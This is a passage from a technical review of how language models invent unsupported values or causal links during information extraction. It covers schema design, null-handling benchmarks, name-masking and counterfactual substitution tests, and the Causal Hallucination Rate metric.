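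Comparing the masked and unmasked answers is a useful audit because every disagreement shows where a name changed the answer, though it doubles the number of model calls. For disaster reports, one could mask the storm, the towns and the date, and see which causal links disappear. Those links probably came from what the model learned about the event in training. The audit would miss an unsupported link such as (flooding, power outage), since that link doesn't depend on any name.

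The study's texts are much shorter and tidier than real ones, each prompt ran only once, and the celebrities come mostly from film, sport, music and politics, so its exact rates can't be assumed to hold for other material. Still, the difference between a famous name and an unrelated one in the same sentence is hard to explain except by recall.

### One input in three formats

Wang and Song's standard prompt used the same form for every name and always allowed the answer "cannot determine", so the experiment isolates recall. A model can also invent an answer when it has nothing to recall, if the output form does not allow it to abstain.

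Extraction software usually has a model write its output in JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields and the values each can take. A field may accept any text or only one of a fixed set of options, such as "positive", "negative" or "mixed". If a field is required, the output is invalid without it. An escape value is an option such as "insufficient evidence" or null, the JSON symbol for no value.

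Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, kept the input fixed and changed only the output format. One set of inputs was 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting. The replies didn't exist, so no model could have learned in training what they said.

The models answered in free prose, in JSON with an escape value for every field, and in JSON with required fields and no escape value. The table shows how often they described a reaction anyway. Most cells are based on 40 trials.

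| | Free prose | JSON with escape | JSON, required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 results are the clearest evidence that a form can cause a model to invent an answer. When it answered in prose, the model wrote almost every time that it had no replies to go on. When the form included the escape value, it used that value every time. When Usman removed the escape value, it filled in a public mood for every post.

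Claude Haiku's 0% came from breaking the format. In all 40 trials, it explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus also broke the format in 39 of its 53 trials with required fields. This is honest, but a program that requires JSON will treat it as a crash.

The other results don't fit the claim that the schema causes models to invent reactions. Sonnet and most of the open models also described nonexistent reactions in prose, without a schema. Sonnet invented reactions slightly less often in JSON than in prose. For these models the problem is a general failure to abstain, which a better schema would not fix.

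The comparison between prose and JSON is also inexact, because a program scored the JSON while a language model judged the prose. A second judge agreed with the model 93% of the time. The posts also contained some evidence, since 12,400 likes suggest that some people approved. A strict reader would still reject "mixed" as an account of what the replies said.

### Whether models use the escape value

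An output of 100% with required fields is partly a consequence of the design. If the only permitted moods are positive, negative and mixed, a model has no valid way to indicate that the text doesn't give a mood. That column therefore measures whether a model follows the required format. The column with the escape value is more informative, because there a model can indicate that the answer is missing and still follow the format.

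Usman then used constrained decoding, in which software stops the model from writing any word that would break the schema. When the schema had no escape value, five open models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. This result was almost guaranteed, since the software had blocked the alternatives.

In the version with an escape value, all five models still invented a reaction every time. In about 200 trials, they used the escape value 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the mood, the main themes or the sample reaction. A typical output among those 12 gave a positive mood, listed three themes and quoted an imaginary reply, but reported insufficient evidence on controversy.

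Usman concludes that these models detect the escape value but do not use it where it would replace an answer. A simpler explanation is that "positive" is a very common value in a field called sentiment, while controversy is a less familiar field with no obvious default. The 12 cases came from only two of the five models, which is too few to decide between the explanations. Under either explanation, adding an escape value to the schema does not guarantee that a small open model will use it.

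A similar failure occurs in relation extraction. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) tested pairs of names that appear in the same sentence, with "NO-RELATION" among the permitted labels. Of the pairs that should have been labeled "NO-RELATION", 96.9% were assigned a relation. This test is closer to the Mill Road problem than Usman's is, because both items are in the text and only the connection between them is missing. But it doesn't distinguish recall from compliance with the form, and models have improved a good deal since 2025.

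Instructions don't reliably make up for a bad schema. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and repeated the run with required fields. The instruction had no effect on GPT-5.5 or three of the open models. Phi-4, another open model, went from inventing every answer to always returning null. These results are rough, with ten trials per model, but a developer who fixes a prompt and later changes the output format would be wise to test the prompt again.

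### Which fields models invent

Usman's other inputs were 20 customer support tickets. Each gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The required fields were the customer's mood, the main complaints and a representative quotation.

GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or had the escape value, but it invented something in every ticket when the fields were required. It filled in the mood all 20 times, typically inferring from the high priority and repeated contacts that the customer was frustrated. It invented complaints in three tickets but no quotations. The quotation field accepted any text, and GPT-5.5 wrote there that no quotation was available.

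Most of the errors came from the field with a fixed set of options. Usman considers lists with a minimum number of entries equally dangerous, but the complaints field, which had such a minimum, produced errors in three of 20 cases, which doesn't support that claim. The abstract also says that GPT-5.5 invented customer quotes, but the ticket results contradict this.

As a control, Usman supplied the transcript, and GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models then filled in every field correctly in all 20 tickets. So the Claude models, which had invented nothing about the customers in any format, had not simply been refusing the task.

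Results can also depend heavily on the subject. Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of the required-field trials but never invented the mood of a customer in the tickets, so a model that passes a test on customer calls could still fail on disaster posts. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage attributing unstated feelings to a particular person more than generalising about a crowd.

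These samples are small, and the inputs are synthetic. A score of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, and a score of 0 out of 20 with a true rate of about 16%. Usman also accessed the commercial models through the vendors' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions.

Schemas for causal extraction vary in how much they force an answer. If the schema asks for a list of pairs, the model can abstain by returning an empty list. A damage form with a required "cause of outage" field and only the options flood, wind and fire forces the model to invent a cause when the resident's post doesn't give one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted in 2024 that OpenAI's structured output mode launched with every field required. A required field can still permit null, but the developer has to remember to allow it.

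### Gaps in hydropower licences

Real documents often lack the requested information, so experimenters don't need to remove it. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) split eight US hydropower licences into 209 passages of about 1,000 words. They asked seven open models to extract the same 17 fields from each passage, including the dam's name, its minimum water flow and its stream temperature rules. A single passage would rarely contain all of these, and the prompt told models to return null for anything absent.

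The smallest models rarely left a field empty. Llama 1B had a recall of 0.99 but a precision of 0.19, so more than four out of five of the values it returned were wrong. Llama 70B had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.88. Yoon and colleagues argue that near-perfect recall in a small model is a warning sign, because a model can achieve it by filling in every field.

That warning is useful, but the study doesn't count invented values directly. Values that a model misread from the passage also lower precision. A model as small as Llama 1B probably didn't find 99% of the correct values. The scoring may have counted a field as missed only when the model left it blank, though the paper doesn't say so.

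The researchers also had each model check its own answers and reject unsupported ones. Under the strictest check, Qwen 14B rejected 91% of its values, yet its recall rose from 0.49 to 1.00. This also suggests a problem with the scoring, because deleting answers can't recover information that the model had failed to extract.

The reference labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, produced them, and the researchers loosened its instructions after it rejected too many values. Some values counted as invented may therefore be facts in the text that GPT-4o mini missed.

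Small models are unlikely to have memorised the minimum flow at a particular dam, so compliance with the 17-field form seems a better explanation than recall. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't test the models in free prose or compare familiar dams with unfamiliar ones.

Asking the models first whether the information was present didn't help. In one version, they answered yes, no or maybe for each field before extracting anything, and Qwen 32B's precision fell from 0.69 to 0.03 while its recall rose to 0.99. Yoon and colleagues suggest that some models may lose track across several prompts. If that is the cause, the failure reflects the procedure more than the models' ability to recognise missing information.

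### Null, missing and invented values

To count inventions properly, a scorer has to treat an empty field as an answer that can be right or wrong. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) distinguish between fields that contain a value, fields that contain an explicit null, and fields that are missing from the output. Leaving out a field when the document has a value for it is an omission, while supplying a value when the correct answer is null is an invention, which they call a hallucination.

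The distinction matters because the two errors have different remedies. An analyst who sees an empty field knows to look for the information elsewhere, but one who sees an invented value has no reason to look.

Ferguson and colleagues had people label 35 documents and tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 4.6% of the fields passed. Most failures came from invalid output rather than invented values. No model produced valid output for the financial reports, whose 369-field schema accounted for 84% of all fields. When the output was valid, 72.9% of the fields passed. The main results don't include a separate rate for invented values, though it can be calculated with the scoring method.

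Newer systems do far better on ordinary forms. LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software, has published a different benchmark that is also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes inventing a value for a blank field as the typical failure on dense forms, and the benchmark gives credit for correctly returning null. On dense documents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 95.4%, almost the same as LlamaIndex's own best product, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 82.4%.

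Zhang, Xu and colleagues published a harder version, *ExtractBench Pro*, in November 2026. They generated 100 documents with features such as unusual definitions, diagrams and maps. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of them without an error, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59. The researchers chose documents that earlier systems had failed on, so results should be better on an ordinary collection. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the errors were inventions.

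Both LlamaIndex benchmarks calculate F1 over all the fields, counting a correct null as a correct field. Suppose a damage form has 100 fields, of which 20 should be blank. One extractor reads the other 80 correctly but invents values for five of the blanks. Another invents nothing but leaves five of the 80 empty. Both get 95 fields right and score 95%, but the first invented values for a quarter of the fields that should be blank. Dividing the number of invented values by the number of fields that should be blank would show this, and any benchmark that labels its nulls already has the data to calculate it.

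## Experiments that change names or facts in the text

Fields that should be left blank expose a model that invents answers, but most of the relations an extractor returns do appear somewhere in the text. A substitution test can help show whether the model drew those relations from the text or from its priors. The tester changes a name or fact in the text, runs the extractor again and checks whether the extracted relations change to match.

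### Three edits to one passage

Take a short passage about a real flood (the wording is invented):

> Katrina pushed the sea into the canals of New Orleans. The floodwalls broke, and water covered most of the city.

The tester can mask the names, so that "[STORM]" pushes the sea into the canals of "[CITY]". The tester can also replace them with invented ones, so that a storm called Odalie floods a city called Port Verrin. Or the tester can keep the names and reverse the claim:

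> Katrina poured rain on New Orleans for hours. Water covered most of the city, and its weight broke the floodwalls from the inside.

The table shows how three hypothetical extractors would link the floodwalls to the flood. The first uses only the text, the second uses only memorized facts about Katrina, and the third has no facts about Katrina but uses the general assumption that broken floodwalls cause floods.

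| | Reads the text | Recalls Katrina | Expects the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | (floodwall failure, flooding) | (floodwall failure, flooding) | (floodwall failure, flooding) |
| **Masked** | (floodwall failure, flooding) | no link | (floodwall failure, flooding) |
| **Invented names** | (floodwall failure, flooding) | no link | (floodwall failure, flooding) |
| **Reversed** | (flooding, floodwall failure) | (floodwall failure, flooding) | (floodwall failure, flooding) |

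Masking or replacing names can detect an extractor's reliance on memorized facts about Hurricane Katrina, but not its reliance on expectations about what usually happens. Of these tests, only reversing the facts in the passage detects both, because the text then contradicts what the model has learned. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

Masking a name removes every clue in it but makes the text look odd. An invented name keeps the sentence natural but can still carry clues. For example, "Port Verrin" sounds like a town on the coast. Neither edit guarantees that the original place is hidden, since a storm surge, canals and broken floodwalls may together be enough to identify New Orleans.

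### Masked names and swapped answers

Developers first masked names to build better extractors. An extractor trained on sentences in which annotators had marked two names and labeled the relation between them could score well by learning which names go together. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) describes a remedy from 2017, which replaces each name with a label giving only its type and role, such as "person, subject". *Improving Relation Extraction by Pre-trained Language Representations* (2019) describes four masks, of which one hides everything and the others leave the type, the role or both. Comparing the scores shows whether an extractor relied on the name itself or only on its type, such as person.

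*More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) compares extractors that saw only the two names with extractors that saw the sentence with the names masked. In some cases the extractors that saw only the names did better, although a person would rely mostly on the sentence.

Names carry useful information as well as bias, so masking them can raise or lower a score. On TACRED, a standard collection of labelled sentences, *TACRED Revisited* reports an F1 of 63.9 for an extractor built on the early language model BERT, and 66.7 with masked names. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) found that masking lowered a stronger extractor's F1 on TACRED from 71.1 to 63.6. Replacing the names in the test sentences with names absent from the training data lowered it to 63.8. On financial text, the same replacement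 lowered the stronger extractor's F1 only from 75.0 to 73.4, so how much an extractor relies on names seems to vary by subject.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, changed facts rather than hiding names. They paired questions with passages that contained the answer, then replaced every mention of the answer with something else of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute or something else when it read the altered passage.

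> Memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times out of 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. The formula excludes the 30 other answers, although the edit clearly disrupted the model's output in those cases too.

The main tests used T5, a Google model that the researchers trained further on questions and passages. When trained on questions from Google searches, T5 gave the original answer, rather than the one in the altered passage, up to 20% of the time. When trained on questions about news stories, it did so up to 75% of the time. For questions like those in the training data, this rate rose from under 15% in the smallest T5 to at least 50% in the largest. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the rate from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions the model had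 already seen.

Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, applied the method to relations in whole documents, which is harder because a new name has to replace the old one everywhere and fit every relation. Their program chose names that occur in similar relations and among similar words, and it kept an altered document only if at least 70% of the relations had changed. For example, an article about an Eminem album became one about a Marilyn Manson album called "London Calling".

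Of the relations that an extractor got right in the original documents, it got 68.6% right in the altered ones. Training the extractor on altered documents raised this to 89.5%. Training it on a mixture of original and altered documents gave 88.3% and lowered F1 on real articles only slightly, from 78.0 to 76.3.

Modarressi and colleagues conclude that the first extractor got more than 30% of its correct relations from biases about names and facts. This estimate is probably too high, because the extractor trained on altered documents still failed about 10% of the time, and five of the 50 altered relations the team checked by hand were implausible. One missed relation they give as an example concerns a hit single called "The Ultimate Collection", which sounds like an album. If faulty edits and ordinary mistakes explain about 10 points of the loss, the biases explain about 20.

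### MemoReason

These extractors are small by current standards. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They took the opening sections of 100 documents on well-known subjects across nine themes, including natural disasters, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. That gave 1,200 questions about real text and 12,000 about invented text.

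The replacements had to follow rules: the dead and injured still had to add up to the stated number of casualties, events had to stay in order, and lifespans had to be realistic. The researchers searched the web to confirm that the invented names didn't exist. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

Some questions could be answered with a fact stated in the document, while others required arithmetic, a comparison of dates or some other inference. Every model did worse on the invented text when the correct answer changed along with the names and numbers. The drop on stated facts ranged from 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points and was statistically significant for six of the nine models. The drop on questions that required reasoning ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points and was significant for all nine.

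Among the reasoning questions, those that needed an inference other than arithmetic or dates had the largest drops, ranging from 7.4 to 15.7 points. Finding a stated fact resembles extracting a relation marked by "because", while inference is closer to working out an unstated cause, such as why the ambulance on Mill Road turned back. Unfamiliar names may therefore hurt the extraction of implied causal links more than that of explicit ones.

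Partly invented documents create knowledge conflicts because they attach false facts to names a model knows, whereas a model has learned nothing about wholly invented names such as Port Verrin. Tighidet and colleagues tested seven models on documents with varying amounts of invented content and found the lowest accuracy when they had replaced between 50% and 80% of the names and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% on real text to 91.9% at 80% replacement, then recovered to 92.3% when everything was invented. Five other models recovered by similar amounts, all under one point, and the seventh barely changed. This pattern is consistent with knowledge conflict, but the recoveries are small enough to be chance.

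### What a drop in accuracy shows

Answering from memory instead of from the text seems to explain little of the drops. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often models' wrong answers about the invented documents were the right answers about the real ones. They report a "shortcut rate" of 1.0% to 3.2% on the reasoning questions and no more than 1.0% on stated facts.

They present these rates as shares of the failures, but the published figures don't fit that description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 1.0% on stated facts with 41 failures, but a single copied answer out of 41 would be 2.4%. According to an appendix, the rate is an average over questions, and a question the model never got wrong counts as zero. Those zeros make copying look rarer than it is.

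But the true share has an upper limit. Claude's rate of 2.01% over 300 reasoning questions is equivalent to about six questions on which every failure was a copy. Each question had ten invented versions, so between 6 and 60 of Claude's 325 failures were copies, or 2% to 19%. The same calculation gives lower maximums for the other eight models. Copying is therefore a minor cause of these failures, though it may account for more than 1% to 3% of them.

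Invented names may also leave a model with no remembered facts to copy. To test this, the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, so that a model could still recall the real figures. The shortcut rate in four models stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%.

A lower score on the altered text shows that a model did better with familiar material, but not that it recalled the answer from memory. An extractor might find the floodwall link in the New Orleans passage but miss it in the Port Verrin one for several reasons. Familiar names may make it easier to track who did what, or knowledge of Katrina may help it interpret a vague sentence. It may also recall the correct answer for New Orleans, which would go unnoticed because the text supports the same answer. Distinguishing these explanations would take other evidence, such as measurements inside the model.

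Two of the team's other results are also evidence against explaining the drop by remembered names alone. In the one model they examined, documents with more common names didn't show a larger drop. Changing only the numbers and dates lowered one Qwen model's score by 4.5 points on questions whose correct answer had stayed the same.

A tester who suspects copying should therefore count how often the old answer reappears. In the reversed New Orleans passage, the old answer is (floodwall failure, flooding). An extractor that returns this pair has contradicted the text in the way we would expect from its training, while one that returns nothing may only have failed to process the passage.

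### Stories that reverse cause and effect

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) reversed causes in this way in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all old models now, on roughly 2,500 short stories. Each story followed a chain of events, such as an art exhibition that led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. They asked the models whether one event had caused another.

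Part of the problem was the order in which the stories told the events. Some stories followed the causal order, and others began with the fundraiser and worked back to the exhibition. GPT-4o, the model covered in the main results, did very well on stories in causal order and much worse on reversed ones, because it often took the first event mentioned to be the cause. Human readers reconstructed the correct chain 98% of the time.

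Residents also often mention the effect before the cause. A post might read "Stuck in the trailer park, creek's over the road" (an invented example), and an extractor with GPT-4o's tendency might report that the stranded residents caused the flood. Most people would spot that mistake, but they might miss a similar one in a post about a blocked drain and a flooded street, because either could cause the other.

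The other problem was that GPT-4o generally found the right causal relation only when the story matched its prior knowledge. In one story that conflicted with that knowledge, a stressful job leads to lost sleep, the lost sleep makes a woman cheerful, and her good mood sharpens her mind.

Yamin and colleagues then built stories from real sentences in CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims taken from the web. They had the model flag atypical causal links and compared its accuracy on the flagged links with its accuracy on the rest.

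| | Story fits expectations | Story conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about one pair of events | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Asked to reason step by step first | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Asked for the whole causal graph | 97.9% | 93.2% |

For a yes-or-no question, 52.1% is hardly better than guessing. But when the model wrote out the whole graph and the researchers took the answer from it, the conflict between the story and the model's prior knowledge made little difference. This is encouraging for relation extraction, because an extractor also lists links instead of answering questions about one pair at a time. In the tests where the researchers gave the graph back to the model along with the story, the benefit disappeared, so a second pass that checks whether the text supports each link could make the results worse.

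The good result for graphs has a limitation, because every event in these stories belonged to a single chain. The model only had to put the events in order. It never had to decide whether two events in the same story were connected, which is the decision that matters for the flooding and the power cut on Mill Road.

The low scores on single pairs may also exaggerate the effect of prior knowledge. One of the conflicting pairs linked the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices, which takes several steps to infer. A model may answer "no" because it does not combine several claims, as a strict annotator might. Events far apart in a chain are more likely to seem unrelated, so distance could explain some of the difference between the columns.

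### Why some models follow the text and others resist

The evidence seems contradictory. The models that Longpre and colleagues tested often kept their old answers when the text changed, but the newer models that Wang and Song tested never replaced a stated occupation, age or country with a remembered one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that such experiments put models in different situations and should not be compared directly.

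Jeripity Venkata tested models in three situations, pairing each question, such as who directed a film, with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. In the first, the model saw only the document and the question. In the second, it had already given its own answer before the document contradicted it. In the third, the instructions said which source to trust. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer. The first two columns cover about 450 questions per model, and the others cover 100.

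| | Document only | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instructions had by far the largest effect. The subject's fame also had an effect, mainly after a model had already given an answer. After answering from memory, Claude switched to the document's answer for 95% of the subjects with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, but only 72% of those with the most-viewed pages.

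An extraction prompt normally supplies a text and tells the model to use nothing else, so a current model should nearly always report a clearly stated fact, even when the fact contradicts its training. The second column shows a risk of running extraction as a long conversation. If a model has already discussed what caused the damage in Hurricane Irma, it may be less likely to extract a different cause from a later post. Starting a new session for each batch of posts would avoid this.

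The framework is less convincing about the older results. Jeripity Venkata says that the models in Longpre and colleagues' study ignored the document about 47% of the time, which doesn't match the rates that study reported. Jeripity Venkata suggests they did so because swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer, which makes the passage seem unreliable. This explanation may be right, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it.

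Training is a better-supported explanation. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied more on memory when the passages it was trained with often lacked the answer. It had learned to use passages less because they often didn't help. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on the search questions for a model trained with several passages per question.

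Models also do worse when they have to follow the text and use their own knowledge at the same time. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask, for example, which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to apply the false premise and still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 similar yes-or-no questions about causes. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise agreed with the models' prior knowledge, 60% to 75% when it added new information, and close to 50% when it contradicted that knowledge.

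Some of the questions could confuse a person. One gives the premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asks whether heavy rain therefore helps cacti grow. Extracting implied relations, such as the one between the flooded road and the ambulance, requires this kind of inference, but extracting explicit causal relations only requires reporting what the text says. The near-perfect scores for following a document come from tests in which a single sentence states the answer outright, so they probably overstate how well models would handle an implied cause that contradicts their priors. They also don't show what a model does when the text leaves information out.

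### When the edit causes the error

An engineer who read that floodwater had broken the New Orleans floodwalls from the inside might suspect a mistake in the report. Similarly, a model that returns the usual direction may be correcting an apparent mistake in the text. This is still an extraction error, but a different one from ignoring the text.

Automatic substitution often produces poor edits. Longpre and colleagues had people judge 80 to 100 passages of each kind. When the substitute was another answer of the same type, 84% of the passages read naturally, compared with 98% of the originals, and people identified the intended answer 82% of the time, versus 91% for the originals. Only 16% read naturally when the substitute was of a different type, such as the United Nations replacing Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. On questions like those it had trained on, the model usually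 gave the original answer when a name had replaced a number or date. This may not mean that the model failed to read the passage, since edits that change the answer's type so often make the text unnatural.

Even edits that preserve a passage's meaning can change a model's answer. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The edited passages did not conflict with what the model had learned in training, yet at least 15% of the time the model gave an answer that matched neither name. Some of these mismatches occur because strict scoring rejects correct answers that are worded slightly differently. A tester who had made only contradictory edits would probably have blamed all such answers on the conflict.

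Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, show that a drop in score after names are changed can be hard to interpret. They asked five small open models to tell a relation from its inverse, such as "child" from "father", using the original names, automatically generated names and masks. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6 with the original names, 14.4 with generated names and 53.4 with masks. If unfamiliarity were the cause, masks should have lowered the score at least as much as generated names did. In another test, masking raised Flan-T5's score from 40.2 to 49.3.

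Efeoglu and Paschke warn that the new names may have changed the meaning of some sentences. A relation such as "mother" depends on a person's sex, and the software could replace a woman's name with a man's. It also missed some names, so in one sentence Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez but his son was still called Aage. Some labels may also be wrong. In their printed example, the expected answer for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr is "child", but by the definition supplied with the options it should be "father".

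Edits to disaster reports need similar care. If a tester moves the New Orleans passage to Denver, the storm surge becomes impossible, and a model may process the text correctly but still be less likely to extract the relation. MemoReason's rules prevent many such problems, but they took about two hours of work per document. A quicker check is to ask someone who hasn't seen the original to extract the relations from the edited passage, and to discard the passage if that person can't find the intended relation.

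It also helps to make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a street that plays no part in the flood. If the extractor then stops reporting the floodwall link in 8% of passages, an 8% loss after masking the storm's name is no evidence that it was relying on prior knowledge of Katrina.

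## Scoring against labelled data, and errors in the labels

Evidence-removal and substitution tests mostly rely on text that a tester has written or edited. Researchers can avoid this by using labelled data, which is ordinary text in which annotators have marked the relations it supports. They then count how often a model agrees with the annotators. The score depends on the labels being correct, and in one benchmark nearly half of them seem to have no support in the sentences they are attached to.

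### One question about two events

The simplest labelled test for causes is event causality identification, in which a model receives a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about whether two events in it are causally related. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a Philadelphia food plant suspends a worker, who comes back minutes later with a gun, kills two women and injures another colleague. The two events are "suspended" and "injuring", and the correct answer is yes.

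Pairs that the text does not link matter most here, because they test whether the model adds a link of its own. Gao and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on several datasets, including EventStoryLine, a collection of news reports in which annotators marked causal links. GPT-4 recognised 94.7% of the causal pairs but only 41.4% of the non-causal ones, so it reported a link for more than half of the pairs that had none. Only 27.2% of the links it reported were correct. Gao and colleagues called this tendency causal hallucination, and later researchers have kept the name.

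Another test gave the models pairs of everyday events with no passage. The oldest model, text-davinci-002, wrongly labelled 7.6% of the non-causal pairs in one dataset as causal, while GPT-4 did so for 61.5%. Gao and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the newer models more likely to report causal links.

Some of these errors may come from incorrect labels. The pairs came from multiple-choice questions, such as whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant struck his head or because the assailant took his wallet. The researchers used the incorrect option to make a pair labelled non-causal. But their yes-or-no question doesn't specify which event is the cause, and the man's unconsciousness could have made it easier to take his wallet, so yes is a reasonable answer.

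### The bias since 2023

Models from 2024 had much the same bias. *SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro on EventStoryLine. The models found 83% and 81% of the causal pairs, but only 28% and 24% of the links they reported were correct.

Hao and colleagues then added two labelled examples to each prompt, one causal and one non-causal, chosen because their structure resembled the new case. GPT-4o-mini's precision rose from 28.4% to 48.3%, but its recall fell from 82.9% to 51.5%. The model reported many fewer false links, but it also found almost two fifths fewer true ones.

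It is unclear how strong the bias is in the best current models. The September 2026 survey by Zhao and colleagues still lists causal hallucination as an unsolved problem with poorly understood causes, but it gives no scores for that year's frontier models. Zhao and colleagues also criticise many studies for testing only GPT models or a handful of others. GPT-5.5 drew wrong links from the relevant Irma posts, which suggests that the problem persists, though Jeong and colleagues didn't score those links against the posts themselves.

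### The Causal Hallucination Rate

Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, proposed a single number for the bias:

> Causal Hallucination Rate = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

A positive rate means the model does better on pairs whose answer is yes. For GPT-4 in 2023, the rate was 94.7 − 41.4 = 53.3 points.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of two standard rates. The true positive rate is the share of causal pairs to which the model answers yes, which is the same as its accuracy on them. The false positive rate is the share of non-causal pairs to which it wrongly answers yes, so accuracy on those pairs is 1 minus the false positive rate. Substituting both gives:

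> Causal Hallucination Rate = true positive rate + false positive rate − 1

The formula adds two rates that both measure how often the model answers yes, so it measures a preference for yes, whether or not the answers are right. The table shows what five simple strategies would score.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Causal Hallucination Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always yes** | 100% | 100% | 100 |
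| **Always no** | 0% | 0% | −100 |
| **Coin toss** | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **Every answer right** | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| **Every answer wrong** | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A perfect model and a coin toss get the same rate, so the rate means little without a measure of accuracy. Zhao and Yan report one, the mean of the accuracies on causal and non-causal pairs.

The rate also doesn't show why the model favours yes. A model might link a flood to a power cut because its training makes that link likely, because it tends to answer yes to any question about causes, or because it uses a looser definition of a cause than the annotators did.

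Gao and colleagues' results show that the prompt alone can greatly change the error rate. Without examples, text-davinci-003 wrongly labelled 32% of the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine as causal. With two causal and four non-causal examples in the prompt, that rose to 82%, even though most of the examples were non-causal. With four causal and 48 non-causal examples, it was 23%. The model's prior knowledge of the events was the same in all three runs, so it can't explain the differences.

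A better test would separate non-causal pairs that sound plausible from those that don't. For the Mill Road post, one could ask the model whether the flood caused the power cut, and then whether the power cut caused the creek to burst its banks. A model that answers yes to everything would accept both links, while one that relies on its priors about storms would accept only the first.

### Precision after the bias has gone

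Zhao and Yan used their measure to help reduce the bias in small models through training. Their main example is Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model. A larger Llama model wrote explanations of why pairs of events were or weren't causally related, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. Qwen rephrased these explanations, and the researchers trained it on the rephrased versions. Its Causal Hallucination Rate on EventStoryLine fell from 83.54 to 6.26, and its mean accuracy rose from 52.97% to 66.00%. Training on yes-or-no labels without explanations reduced the rate only to 66.67.

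In one of their examples, a lawyer argues that an actress should stay at a recovery centre until a judge approves her placement. Before training, Qwen answered that the argument caused the approval. After training, it answered, as they wanted, that the approval was a separate future event, which the text did not attribute to the argument.

Training reduced the Causal Hallucination Rate from 83.54 to 6.26, but the share of reported links that are correct improved much less. Zhao and Yan don't report this share, but it can be calculated from their figures. The true positive rate, which equals the mean accuracy plus half the Causal Hallucination Rate, fell from 94.7% to 69.1% after training. The false positive rate, which they report directly, fell from 88.8% to 37.1%. Their test sets contain 3,184 causal and 14,814 non-causal pairs in total.

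| Qwen2.5-1.5B on EventStoryLine (reconstructed counts) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True links reported, out of 3,184 | 3,017 | 2,201 |
| False links reported, out of 14,814 | 13,155 | 5,500 |
| Precision | 19% | 29% |

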